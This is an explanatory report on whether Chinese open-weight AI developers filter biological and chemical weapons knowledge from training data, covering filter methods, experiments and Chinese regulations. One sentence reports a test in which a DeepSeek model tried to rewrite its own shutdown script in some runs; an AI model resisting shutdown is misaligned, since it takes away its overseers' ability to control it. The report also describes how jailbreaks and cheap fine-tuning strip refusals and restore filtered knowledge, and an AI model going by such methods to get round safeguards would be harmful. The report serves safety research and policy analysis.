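# Hazardous-data filtering and risk disclosure by Chinese open-weight AI developers

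## Open-weight models and dangerous knowledge: the background

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Some of the most capable ones come from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Like all large language models, they learn from enormous collections of text, a small part of which covers subjects that could help someone make a weapon, such as the biology of pathogens. Developers can remove that text before training, which is called hazardous-knowledge filtering. The four companies have published little about whether they do this for biological or chemical weapons, so outsiders rely on indirect evidence: the companies' technical papers, their duties under Chinese law, and tests of the finished models.

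### From raw text to a finished model

Developers start by gathering web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. They remove duplicates and garbled pages, then split the rest into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model works through trillions of tokens, predicting each next token as it goes. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. After every batch of text, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. The weights are the model's billions or even trillions of numerical parameters. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report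 for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes them as the numbers that define a model's behaviour and capture what it has learned.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained to hold a conversation or refuse requests. What the model learned from a virology textbook is spread across the same numerical weights that store its grammar and its French, so an engineer cannot open the model file and delete the virology. It is much simpler to leave the textbook out of the training data from the start.

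Developers then post-train the base model. They show it examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to favor whatever scored well. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant, and can also add a great deal of skill. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's current flagship as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, with far more computing power spent on reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas. Many developers also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A model can learn about a subject this way even if its original training data included no documents on it.

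The last step is release. A company can host the model on its own servers and let people use it through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. It can also publish the weights, usually on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Many companies do both.

### Where a developer can act against misuse

Developers can first limit a model's dangerous knowledge when they choose its training data. Moonshot did this for hacking before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack-related material from training so that the open release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts. On its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of tasks, the released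 version 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed a modest part of the gain from the new training. Because K3.1 Pro is K3 with further post-training, the cuts probably affected only material added at that stage and left in place whatever K3 had learned in pretraining.

During post-training, a developer can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, whether or not it could answer them. The training examples pair these requests with polite refusals, and the grader penalises compliance. A company may use different measures for different dangers, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max, released on 16 November 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Alibaba removed data meant to improve cyberattack skills but kept data for defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks,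 Stan reports that Alibaba added safety training, which changes what a model will say but does not necessarily remove its ability to answer.

Refusals are a model-level safeguard, built into the weights. System-level safeguards run around the model, on the host's servers. They include classifiers, smaller programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones, and monitoring that lets staff spot and close suspicious accounts. These safeguards can make a large difference. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with the filters on. The test did not involve weapons, but system-level safeguards can make a similar difference for any kind of misuse.

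A developer can also delay releasing a model's weights. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, saying that the model had become better at finding security holes than planned and needed hardening first. It published them on 28 August (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

### What changes when the weights are public

A company that hosts a model sees users' requests and can ban a user, tighten a classifier, or replace the model for everyone overnight. A downloaded copy runs on someone else's machine, and the developer sees none of the prompts. If a tester later finds that the model gives dangerous help, the developer can publish a corrected version, but only people who choose to download it will have it, and someone with bad intentions has reason to keep the old file. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models "come with no undo button". Moonshot published the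 weights of the original Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 for developers to download, fine-tune and deploy (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*), and nothing it did to K3.1 Pro in October alters those copies.

Publishing a model's weights also removes some safeguards, because the company's classifiers and account monitoring run on its own servers and aren't part of the download. Whoever runs the copy may add their own safeguards or none at all. The model's tendency to refuse certain requests is part of the weights, but users can get around it with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. They can also fine-tune the model, training it further on new data until it stops refusing. Özcan and colleagues say such changes require minimal cost and effort, and they cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally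 weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for a harmless purpose.

ChinaTechNews reported that, under a risk policy DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, approval to offer a model through its hosted service no longer covers release of the weights, which now needs separate approval. Staff must also test any model being considered for open release without the service-level safeguards, because downstream users could run it without them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

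Licences do little to prevent misuse. DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Even a stricter licence is hard to enforce against anonymous downloaders, and Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military users adopted models from the US company Meta although its licence forbade it. Hardware is more of an obstacle for the largest models, which need racks of specialised chips, but someone who wants to misuse a model can rent those chips, and smaller models need much less hardware.

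"Open-weight" differs from "open-source". In science and software, open source traditionally means that others can inspect everything, including code, data and methods. Most open AI releases include only the weights and some documentation, so anyone can put questions to a downloaded model, but nobody outside the company can read the training data to see what was filtered out.

There is still a serious case for publishing model weights. DeepSeek argues in its policy that open distribution speeds up academic research, supports economic innovation and lets outsiders examine how a model behaves. Outside examination does help safety research, because testers who have the weights can try things that no hosted service would allow.

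### The four developers and their current models

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and became famous worldwide in January 2025 with R1, a model trained to reason step by step. The company has released new versions every few months since. The latest model in its release list is V4.1-Flash-1017, dated 17 October 2026. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), part of a regular survey of open releases, included it that month. In December, *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* (崔, 2026), an article for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reported that DeepSeek was serving large-scale user traffic with V4.1-Flash on Huawei chips.

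Alibaba, the e-commerce group, develops the Qwen family. Earlier Qwen flagships came with open weights, but Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, is available only through Alibaba's own services. On 4 December 2026, Alibaba released its newest open model, the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. According to *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal ifeng (凤凰网), the model has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them at each step, and a compressed version runs on a single consumer graphics card, the kind found in a good gaming computer.

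Moonshot AI, a start-up that makes the Kimi models, still publishes the weights of its best ones, unlike Alibaba. It posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Z.ai is the international name of Zhipu AI, a company with roots in Tsinghua University. In June, *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) reported that the company's GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to rank among the top three in the world on a major benchmark. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai held back for two weeks in August, is its latest flagship with public weights. On 23 November Z.ai opened the successor, GLM-5.4, to subscribers of its coding service and promised an API once a safety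 assessment was complete, followed by a "responsible" release of the weights, according to *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (第一财经, 2026), a notice from the business news service Yicai.

These models trail the best American ones, but they are very widely used. Сизов (2026), in *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*, cited a Bloomberg report that Qwen is the most downloaded open-weight family in the world. An earlier Bloomberg story said Alibaba's models had been downloaded 3 billion times by August 2026. Download counts are a rough measure of use, since one automated system can fetch the same file thousands of times and one download can serve thousands of people. They also vary greatly from model to model. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that a month after its release in November 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2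 Thinking had only 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age, and under 5% as many as gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

### Weapons-relevant knowledge, and why biology stands out

Weapons-relevant knowledge is anything that would help a person obtain, make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. It ranges from facts in university textbooks to the practical know-how of specialists. Most of it is dual-use, meaning that it has legitimate scientific uses but could also contribute to a weapon. For example, a study of why one virus spreads more easily than another is useful to people who design vaccines, but it could also help someone make a biological weapon. Filtering the study out of a model's training data protects against misuse but also makes the model somewhat less useful for legitimate research.

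Biology draws the most attention mainly because of how biological weapons differ from nuclear and chemical ones. A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, which is scarce and closely guarded by governments. The harm from a chemical weapon depends heavily on how much of the substance someone can produce and deliver. A contagious pathogen can multiply and spread on its own, so a small group could in principle cause harm far out of proportion to its resources. Life-science equipment is also widely available, so expertise makes up a larger share of the barrier, and a language model might supply it. How far written advice can substitute for hands-on laboratory skill is disputed. Özcan and colleagues, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, describe a broad consensus that future models will probably give significant help to motivated users of average expertise, with threats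 ranging from the creation of new pathogens to automated cyberattacks.

The Chinese developers' recent announcements are mostly about the cyber end of that range. Moonshot's data cuts and Z.ai's delay both concerned hacking. DeepSeek's policy, however, also covers chemical and biological risks, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, TechNode reported. A company's announcement that it has removed hacking material from its training data is not evidence of whether it has removed biology material too.

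### Five questions

Debate about these models often runs several things together. Someone sees a model decline a question about a pathogen and concludes that the developer filtered its data, or finds no mention of filtering in a technical paper and concludes that none took place. Neither conclusion follows. A developer may filter and keep quiet about it. A filtered model may still piece together an answer from what remains, or may have picked it up through distillation. An unfiltered model may refuse every time, until someone retrains it. For each model, then, five questions need separate answers:

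- What did the developer filter out of the training data?
- What has the developer disclosed about that filtering, and about the risks of the model?
- What weapons-relevant knowledge does the model have?
- Which requests does it refuse?
- Does the refusal last once anyone can change the weights?

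## Three kinds of data filtering and how they differ

AI developers filter training data for at least three reasons. Quality filtering removes text that would teach a model little, such as duplicated or garbled text. Legal-content filtering removes text that Chinese law or regulation bans. Hazardous-knowledge filtering removes text that would help someone cause mass harm. A company that reports "filtering harmful content" may mean any of these, and it can do one thoroughly without doing the others.

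### Purpose, target and method

Quality filtering is meant to make a model more capable. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a model with openly documented data, describes a typical sequence. The developers started with 252.6 billion web documents, used simple rules to discard the worst, and kept only pages in English. They then removed exact copies, near-copies and passages that recurred across documents. Many developers add a classifier, a small model that scores each document. The pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) scores writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and drops documents that score too low on any of the four. This step cut the collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion.

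The safety score in that list is one of four measures of surface text quality and may have nothing to do with weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also uses "safety" loosely, applying the term to the removal of duplicates, personal information and sexual content from pretraining data. It leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future work. It is also unclear what "safety" means in the labels that Alibaba's Qwen team attaches to its training text.

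Legal-content filtering targets content on a regulator's list of banned material, regardless of the text's quality. Like the other filters, it can use keyword lists and classifiers, so the software can be very similar.

Hazardous-knowledge filtering limits what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says a developer might remove material such as detailed protocols for engineering pathogens and procedures for turning them into weapons. It classes data filtering as a "capability limitation", separate from refusal training and monitoring.

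Quality filtering can work against hazardous-knowledge filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, needed models that knew some medicine so they could test ways of removing that knowledge. Even their largest models did poorly on medical tests after training on an ordinary web dataset, so they switched to a version that a quality filter had narrowed to educational pages, which contained enough biomedical text. A developer who selects for well-written, informative science will tend to keep more virology, including the sensitive material.

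### Four hard cases

| Text | Quality filter | Legal-content filter | Hazardous-knowledge filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| University virology textbook | Keeps it | Keeps it | Doubtful |
| Violent news report | Keeps it | Depends on how the rules treat violence | Keeps it, unless it gives technical detail about a weapon |
| Banned political essay | Keeps it | Removes it | Keeps it |
| Garbled copy of a dangerous protocol | Probably removes it | May miss it | Should remove it, but may miss it |

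The textbook is the hardest of the four. Most of it is ordinary science that medical students need, but a few chapters may cover methods that a weapons programme could use. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, offers one way to separate the two. SecureBio had 15 PhD-level specialists write 542 test prompts in three tiers. The top tier has 249 prompts on the highest-risk information, which models should refuse to give anyone. Another 149 cover dual-use research that models should discuss only with verified researchers, and 144 cover related but harmless biology that models should always explain.

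SecureBio designed these tiers to test refusals, and the middle tier is poorly suited to filtering. A company that hosts a model can give verified researchers access to sensitive material and refuse everyone else, but filtering removes the knowledge for all users. A developer therefore has to choose between meeting researchers' needs and reducing the risk of misuse. Much of the sensitive material in a virology textbook would probably fall in the middle tier.

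The result also depends on how much text the filter removes at a time. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full public account of a hazardous-knowledge filter. Its classifier checked long documents in chunks and rejected the whole document if any chunk scored too high, so a single chapter could get an entire textbook removed. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, which keeps the rest of the document. In one version of their method, the unwanted tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces them.

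The violent news report is unpleasant, but nobody could learn to make a weapon from it. Removing such text may also do less for safety than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick after safety training. They suspect that a model can be toxic without any precise knowledge, but can learn particular scientific facts only from a small set of documents. If they are right, filtering works much better on facts than on bad behaviour.

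A developer could remove every banned essay from its training data without affecting the model's knowledge of pathogens.

A quality filter might happen to remove the garbled protocol. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes building an Arabic model, warns that simple rules can discard informative text with an irregular layout, and *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) makes a similar point about valuable text in general. A hazardous-knowledge filter that searches for keywords may miss the same page, because scanning errors break up the words it looks for. But a quality filter would keep a clean copy of the protocol, which would be far more useful to a model.

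### How a hazardous-knowledge filter works

Experts first define the dangerous topics, though a developer doesn't need to employ these experts itself. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio supplied lists of dangerous biological topics and training datasets for filtering pretraining data, and that these fed directly into the design of several unnamed frontier models. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing public resource, the WMDP-Bio collection, which has 24,453 papers on biology that borders on weapons work and 66,360 on general biology. The first group is a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous text that researchers can work with safely.

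The whole collection then gets a first pass by keyword search, which takes little compute. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from the sensitive papers and check that each was relevant to biological risk, which left 6,178 terms. Their software then searched every document for at least two of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data. The list included broad terms such as "bioinformatics" and "memory b cells", so the search also flagged many ordinary medical documents.

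A classifier then estimates the probability that each flagged document belongs to the dangerous group. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 198,184 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the researchers also had a language model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same subject in other forms.

The developer must then choose a threshold, the score above which it removes a document. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105, so they removed a document if the classifier gave any part of it more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. This removed about 5% of the documents from the last stage of pretraining, which used a smaller, more scientific collection. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2%. A lower threshold catches more dangerous text but also removes more harmless text. The removed documents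 included a news story on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled college basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying.

The last step is to measure how much filtering hurt the model's performance in ordinary science. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of documents in each. They tested both models on weapons-related subjects and on ordinary chemistry and biology, where they expected an imprecise filter to do the most damage. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on the weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing ((33.7 − 30.8) /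 (33.7 − 25) = 33%). There was no significant loss in ordinary science.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can score well on a test and still filter poorly. They tested six ways of spotting dangerous text on documents that a language model had written for the test. A large model following written instructions did best, but it was too expensive to run on the whole collection. When they used it to recheck text that a smaller classifier had flagged, a model trained on the filtered text had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained with no filter. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the test documents.

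O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their full filtering pipeline added 0.83% to the computation needed for training, so the extra computation is a weak excuse for not filtering. The expert judgement and labelled examples that filtering requires are harder to get.

### A worked example

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a developer has 30 trillion tokens of text, and 1 in 10,000 is hazardous. A filter that catches 90% of these 3 billion hazardous tokens removes 2.7 billion and leaves 300 million in the training data.

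Suppose the filter also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless text. That text comes to almost 30 trillion tokens, so the filter removes about 300 billion harmless tokens. Less than 1% of all the text it removes is hazardous.

The general formula uses three quantities: *h*, the hazardous share of the collection; *r*, the share of hazardous text that the filter catches, known as its recall; and *f*, the share of harmless text that it wrongly flags, its false-positive rate. The hazardous share of what the filter removes, known as its precision, is

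*rh* / (*rh* + *f*(1 − *h*)).

With *h* = 0.0001, *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.01, precision is about 0.9%. Because hazardous text is so rare, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Lowering that rate to 0.01% raises precision to 47%. Raising recall to 99% instead barely changes precision, though it cuts the hazardous text the filter misses from 300 million tokens to 30 million.

This is why developers use more than one stage. Suppose a second classifier checks everything the first filter flagged, confirms 95% of the hazardous text, and clears 99% of the harmless text. The developer then loses only 3 billion harmless tokens instead of 300 billion, but 435 million hazardous tokens stay in the training data, up from 300 million.

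Neither 300 million nor 435 million is trivial. Rathi and Radford point out that models which learn efficiently may pick up a subject from a few mislabelled examples. But the text left after filtering may be the vaguest and least useful part, since the most explicit documents are usually the easiest to catch. Only testing the trained model can show which is true in a given case.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

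The figure that a company could most easily publish, the share of data it removed, reveals very little on its own. In the example, a filter that caught no hazardous text at all would remove 1.00% of the collection, and one that caught every hazardous token would remove 1.01%. A useful disclosure would have to include:

- the topics that the filter targeted, at least in outline, and who defined them;
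- how much text the developer checked and how much it removed, for each language and each stage of training;
- the filter's recall and false-positive rate, measured on real documents;
- the scores of matched models, with and without filtering, on both hazardous subjects and ordinary science;
- how much retraining it takes to restore the missing knowledge.

The breakdown by language matters because a filter may work in only one language. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English text, and they suspect this caused errors on translation exercises. A developer that trains on large amounts of Chinese and English text would need error rates for each language. The breakdown by training stage matters because a company might filter its web pages but later add unfiltered scientific papers or answers written by another model.

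Error rates also depend on the test documents. When O'Brien and colleagues tested their keyword list, 44% of the documents it flagged were ones it was meant to catch, but so were more than a third of all the documents in the test. On the open web, where such documents are much rarer, the share of flagged documents that are correctly flagged, called precision, would be far lower. A company that reports precision should therefore also describe the mix of documents in its test.

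Disclosures from American developers also fall well short of this standard. In *gpt oss*, the documentation for its open-weight models, OpenAI reports that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", reusing its filters from GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a companion paper, adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Neither statement gives the amount of hazardous text removed or the filter's error rates. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed similar statements from several leading developers and found that none explained precisely what it had filtered, how much, by what method or how successfully.

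Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed list of dangerous topics could help someone who wants to cause harm. But O'Brien and colleagues published their code, thresholds and error rates while withholding the text they had removed. Moonshot also published hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without its data cuts, the matched comparison in the list above. A developer could do the same for biology without publishing any dangerous documents.

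### What controlled experiments have found

*Deep Ignorance* is the main public test of whether filtering can protect an open-weight model. Researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the full data and others on versions with sensitive biology removed. A strict version left out every document flagged by a keyword search, about 8% of the pretraining data.

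The filtered models did much worse on questions about the target material. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43%, and two of the main filtered models scored 35% and 34%, where guessing would give 25%. On a harder test without answer choices, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered ones scored around the level of chance. Scores on a broad exam of general knowledge fell only slightly, from 44.9% to 43.2% with the strictest filter and to 44.8% with a more selective one.

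O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the sensitive papers. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected only by methods applied after pretraining. Training on harmless encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid one of those methods.

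That resistance is cheap to overcome for someone who has the right data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such retraining run would cost about $50 in rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing is not a major obstacle, but think getting the data may be. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Filtering may therefore stop people who can rent computing but can't judge which papers matter, though it would do much less to stop a trained biologist with access to the literature.

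Filtering also fails when a user supplies the missing information. The filtered models could answer questions about sensitive biology when given the relevant abstract, so a model connected to a search engine might be able to look up what filtering removed. The researchers reply that a person with that search engine could find the same text unaided, which limits how much the model adds. This argument is fair for simple facts but weaker for a model that can combine many papers and explain them to a beginner.

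The models in the study were small and not very capable. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters. There is some evidence that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology. At the largest size, token filtering reduced the model's medical ability as much as training it with 7,000 times less computing power would have. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to using about 30 times less. Both effects grew with model size, but nobody has published a test like this on a model near the scale of the Chinese flagships.

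Two other studies from 2026 are less encouraging about retraining. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others. Retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost performance and cost no more than about $80, even for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters.

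*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much medical text a filtered model had to train on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. A one-billion-parameter model protected only by filtering needed just 100,000 tokens, far fewer than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two tests differ. Predicting medical papers is probably easier to learn than answering hard questions about them, since a model may improve partly by learning how such papers are written. *DETER* also tested a stronger method, which used some of the removed documents every 50 pretraining steps to adjust the model's weights so that it predicted that text worse. Recovery then took about 2.1 million tokens, roughly 20 times as many.

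These experiments suggest that filtering can remove a large part of a model's knowledge of a scientific field while leaving the rest mostly intact, and that its effects last longer than those of the post-training methods researchers have compared it with. Filtering does not make an open-weight model safe against someone with relevant data and some skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, so it is probably better suited to removing knowledge of virology than, say, a tendency to deceive.

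### Adding safety text is a different measure

Some developers and researchers try to make models safer by adding text during training. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), working independently of Alibaba, did this with its Qwen3 base models in *Safety Mid-Training*. They gave each model a mixture of harmful and ordinary requests, and the model wrote out the user's goal, the relevant facts, the possible consequences and a suitable response. Another model removed the poor examples, and the researchers trained the original model on the rest, about 200 million tokens in all. For the 4-billion-parameter version, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 34.1% to 6.6%, and scores on ordinary tasks rose.

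Adding safety data during pretraining, like other safety training, does not remove any knowledge of virology the model has. A company that reports doing this has therefore described a measure closer to refusal training than to filtering, even though filtering and adding safety data both take place early.

Researchers have also tried adding false information, hoping a model would learn the wrong facts about dangerous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the sensitive biology papers with errors, some subtle and some obvious, and mixed the results into the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone. Training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because even inaccurate biology text made them better at guessing the answers.

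## What the law requires developers to remove and report

Chinese rules require AI companies to filter their training data and specify in some detail how to check the result. The rules mainly target politically and socially unacceptable text, and the list of content to remove doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons. A separate, non-binding guidance document recommends that developers exclude weapons data.

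### The Chinese rules on training data

The main binding rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023. They cover services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. Article 7 requires providers to use lawful data sources, respect intellectual property and personal information, and work to make their data more accurate and diverse. Under Article 17, services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include general-purpose chatbots, need a security assessment and a filing with the regulator.

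TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which sets a test for whether a dataset is clean enough. The Measures contain no such test. SESEC's *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements* describes the TC260 text as a supporting document for the Measures.

The Standardization Administration of China then issued two national standards in April 2025, and both took effect that November. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654, 2025) carries over much of the 2024 text. *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (GB/T 45652, 2025) covers pretraining and fine-tuning data in more detail.

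The "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, so a company doesn't break the law merely by departing from one. The standards get most of their force from the filing process, in which officials can use GB/T 45654 as a checklist. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubt that its stricter parts are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

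Three of the four developers helped draft these rules, so they should know them well. Alibaba's cloud company worked on all three documents, Zhipu (Z.ai) on the 2024 one, and DeepSeek on GB/T 45654.

### How a data source passes or fails

A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. Before collecting from a source, the developer checks a random sample by hand, by keyword or with a classifier. If more than 5% of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy information", the developer may not collect from that source. After collecting, the developer samples the data again and may not train on any source that now exceeds 5%.

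GB/T 45652 requires developers to filter all training data from the sources that pass and keep a record of the results. They must build separate keyword lists and classifiers for each language, and label each document with its origin, such as a web address. If they use foreign data, they must mix in a "reasonable" share of Chinese data.

The same standard covers post-training. A developer that trains on text from another AI service must record who provided the service, which version it used and when it obtained the text. A company that distils a stronger model should therefore have a record of which model it used.

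The last check is on the finished collection. A person checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% of them must be free of the listed risks. Software then checks at least 10% of the collection, and at least 98% of those items must pass. GB/T 45654 requires a separate test for each medium, such as text, images and video.

These thresholds make sense for common kinds of bad content but would hardly work for rare ones. Suppose that 1 document in 10,000 contains hazardous science, the hypothetical rate used in the worked example on filtering. A sample of 4,000 would contain 0.4 such documents on average, and about two samples in three would contain none (0.9999^4000 ≈ 0.67). The pass mark allows up to 160 bad documents in the sample, so a collection with all of its weapons text intact would pass easily, even if weapons knowledge were on the list. Only the filter that runs over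 the whole collection could catch that text, and only if its keywords and classifiers were designed to detect it.

### What counts as illegal and unhealthy

GB/T 45654 lists the same 31 risks, in five groups, as the 2024 document. The 29 risks in the first four groups count toward the 5% limit on sources.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, pornography |
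| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine or finance |

The list does not include weapons knowledge. Some entries come close, such as promoting terrorism, endangering national security, and harming another person's health. A catch-all covers other content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit. An official could probably fit a bomb recipe under one of these, but an ordinary research paper on how a virus spreads between mammals fits none of them, even if it might be useful to someone planning an attack. CSET translated a draft of GB/T 45652 under the title *Safety Specifications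 for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, and explains in a note that "safety" there includes the censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule.

The keyword lists follow the same priorities. A company's list should have at least 10,000 entries, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks in the first group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. None of the entries has to concern pathogens or toxic chemicals. For comparison, *Deep Ignorance* used 6,178 terms for biological risk alone.

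The 2024 document also sets tests for the finished model. The company asks the model at least 300 questions that it should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It must refuse no more than 5% of another set of questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. The questions to refuse need only cover political and social harms and discrimination, so a model could pass without being asked about nerve agents.

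TC260's document mentions biological and chemical weapons once, in its general provisions. These say providers should pay attention to long-term risks, including the use of generative AI to write malware or create such weapons. The document sets no test or threshold for these risks. The requirements and risk list of the 2025 services standard do not mention biological or chemical weapons.

### What the Governance Framework adds

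China's clearest request to filter weapons data is in a different series of documents, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has updated every September since 2024. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), reports that the first version told developers not to train on sensitive data about missiles or about nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

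Version 2.0, from September 2025, explains that models are trained on broad datasets that may include basic knowledge about these weapons, and that some can also use retrieval tools to find information. China Daily quoted a passage warning that extremists or terrorists could use such systems to learn how to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" the weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that AI training data includes dual-use knowledge. Version 2.0 again proposes keeping sensitive data from these fields out of training.

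The framework's proposal for weapons data is hazardous-knowledge filtering, at least in principle, but it is too vague to apply. It has no sample sizes or pass mark, which the data standards do set for banned content. The word "sensitive" could also cover anything from a few weapon designs to much of modern virology.

Framework 2.0 raises two main concerns about open models. A flaw in a widely used model can spread to every product built on it, and open foundation models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". The only countermeasure it proposes is to better assess how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. They still consider the passage significant because it is the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights.

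The framework is not binding. The CAC's announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls it a technical document. It may still have consequences, because Chinese regulators often turn such guidance into standards. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 published a draft plan for the necessary standards four months after the first version, and that rules on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. The guidance on weapons data has not been turned into a standard so far. The two data standards came out seven months after the first framework and do not include weapons data in their list of risks, though drafting may have been well advanced when the framework appeared.

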